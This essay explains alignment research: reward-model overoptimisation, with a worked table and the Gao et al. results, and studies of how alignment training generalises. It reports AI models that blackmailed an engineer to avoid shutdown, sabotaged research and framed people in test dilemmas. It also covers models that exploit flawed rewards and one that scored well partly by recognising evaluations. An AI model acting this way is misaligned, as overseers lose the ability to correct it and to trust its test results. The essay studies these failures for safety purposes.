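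Preference learning only requires people to judge what a machine does. It assumes that they can recognise good work they couldn't do themselves, and that their mistakes are mostly random. These assumptions often hold for a backflip or a joke, but less often for a long program or a medical argument, and the experiments in which training made wrong answers harder to spot suggest that they weaken as models improve. Anthropic has had Claude look for ways to use weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems that outperform them.

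### Optimisation pressure

A reward function can be right almost everywhere and still cause harm when a system maximises it, because the system will select the options that the function wrongly scores highly. Suppose an assistant generates plans at random. Ninety-nine in a hundred are ordinary, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the learned reward scores them perfectly. One in a hundred has a hidden flaw and a true value of −20, but the learned reward gives it 12, more than any ordinary plan. The average error is only 0.32 points (0.01 × 32).

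The assistant considers some number of plans and chooses the one with the highest learned reward.

| Plans considered | Chance that one is flawed | Average learned reward of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | −9.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 12.0 | −20.0 |

A little searching helps the assistant find better ordinary plans, but if it searches more, it will almost certainly find a flawed plan and prefer it to all the others. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the assistant was steadily improving.

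The outcome depends on the kind of error. If the errors were independent of the true values and followed a bell curve as wide as the spread of those values, about half of any gain in learned reward would be real, however hard the assistant searched. The assistant would help its users less than the learned reward predicted, but it would still help them. The disaster in the table comes from rare errors much larger than the differences between ordinary plans. Average accuracy on test data is a poor guide to such errors, since a test of 100 random plans would include no flawed ones more than a third of the time.

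Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they chose the best of many responses, the large model's score followed the formula

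score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the choice had moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Larger reward models kept improving for longer. The experiment could not detect flaws that the large model shared with the smaller ones, so real human judgements might diverge sooner.

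Developers can stop before the peak, penalise movement away from the original model, or collect new judgements as training goes on, which kept PARED's responses from growing. In the example, people could inspect the winning plan and correct its score. This works if they recognise the flaw and the assistant hasn't yet acted on the plan.

A model that learns to exploit one flawed reward would be more dangerous if the habit spread to situations unlike those in training. There is some evidence that bad habits can spread this way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, cites experiments in which models learned a narrow form of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then also gave harmful advice, deceived people or sabotaged safety research. The paper itself investigates whether good behaviour spreads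 too.

### How alignment training generalises

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with one failure to generalise. In 2025 its researchers placed AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model acted by itself, using software tools. They think it fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In one dilemma, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

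Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
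| More examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations. This is probably because the same action can come from many motives, a problem familiar from IRL. An AI that doesn't blackmail an engineer may object to blackmail or may just have ignored the opportunity, and in many of the examples without explanations, it had ignored the opportunity. An explanation helps rule out that possibility.

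In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, so these examples were the least like the test. They still worked as well as a dataset of dilemmas like those in the test that was 28 times larger. The quality of the answers also mattered, as Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

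The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such direct training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation.

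Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that examples don't determine what a model learns from them. They trained models on documents about a written specification of good behaviour, and then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour fits many sets of values until an observer adds assumptions. Here the documents supply the assumptions, so developers have some control over how a model generalises, but they can't judge the result from the examples alone.

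Jagadeesh and colleagues found that good behaviour can spread quite widely. They wrote criteria for 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and used a language model to create difficult conversations in 12 fields. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than one with the same amount of ordinary training. Across all 53 tests, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher, with statistically significant improvements on 30 and significant declines on 3.

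In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, and it exploited flawed rewards in programming tasks less often. This is direct evidence that training can make reward hacking rarer in a field it doesn't cover. The experiment doesn't show how the model would behave after much longer training on a reward that favours cheating.

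Other evidence is less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets to find ones that generalised, and the most obvious approach, training on dilemmas like those in the test, had little effect outside that test. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model's result on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

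Test results can also look better than they should because models recognise the tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations partly because it recognised them as tests. It was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas. Their own experiments used models whose original training text predated the dilemmas' publication, but these models might still have recognised the dilemmas as tests.
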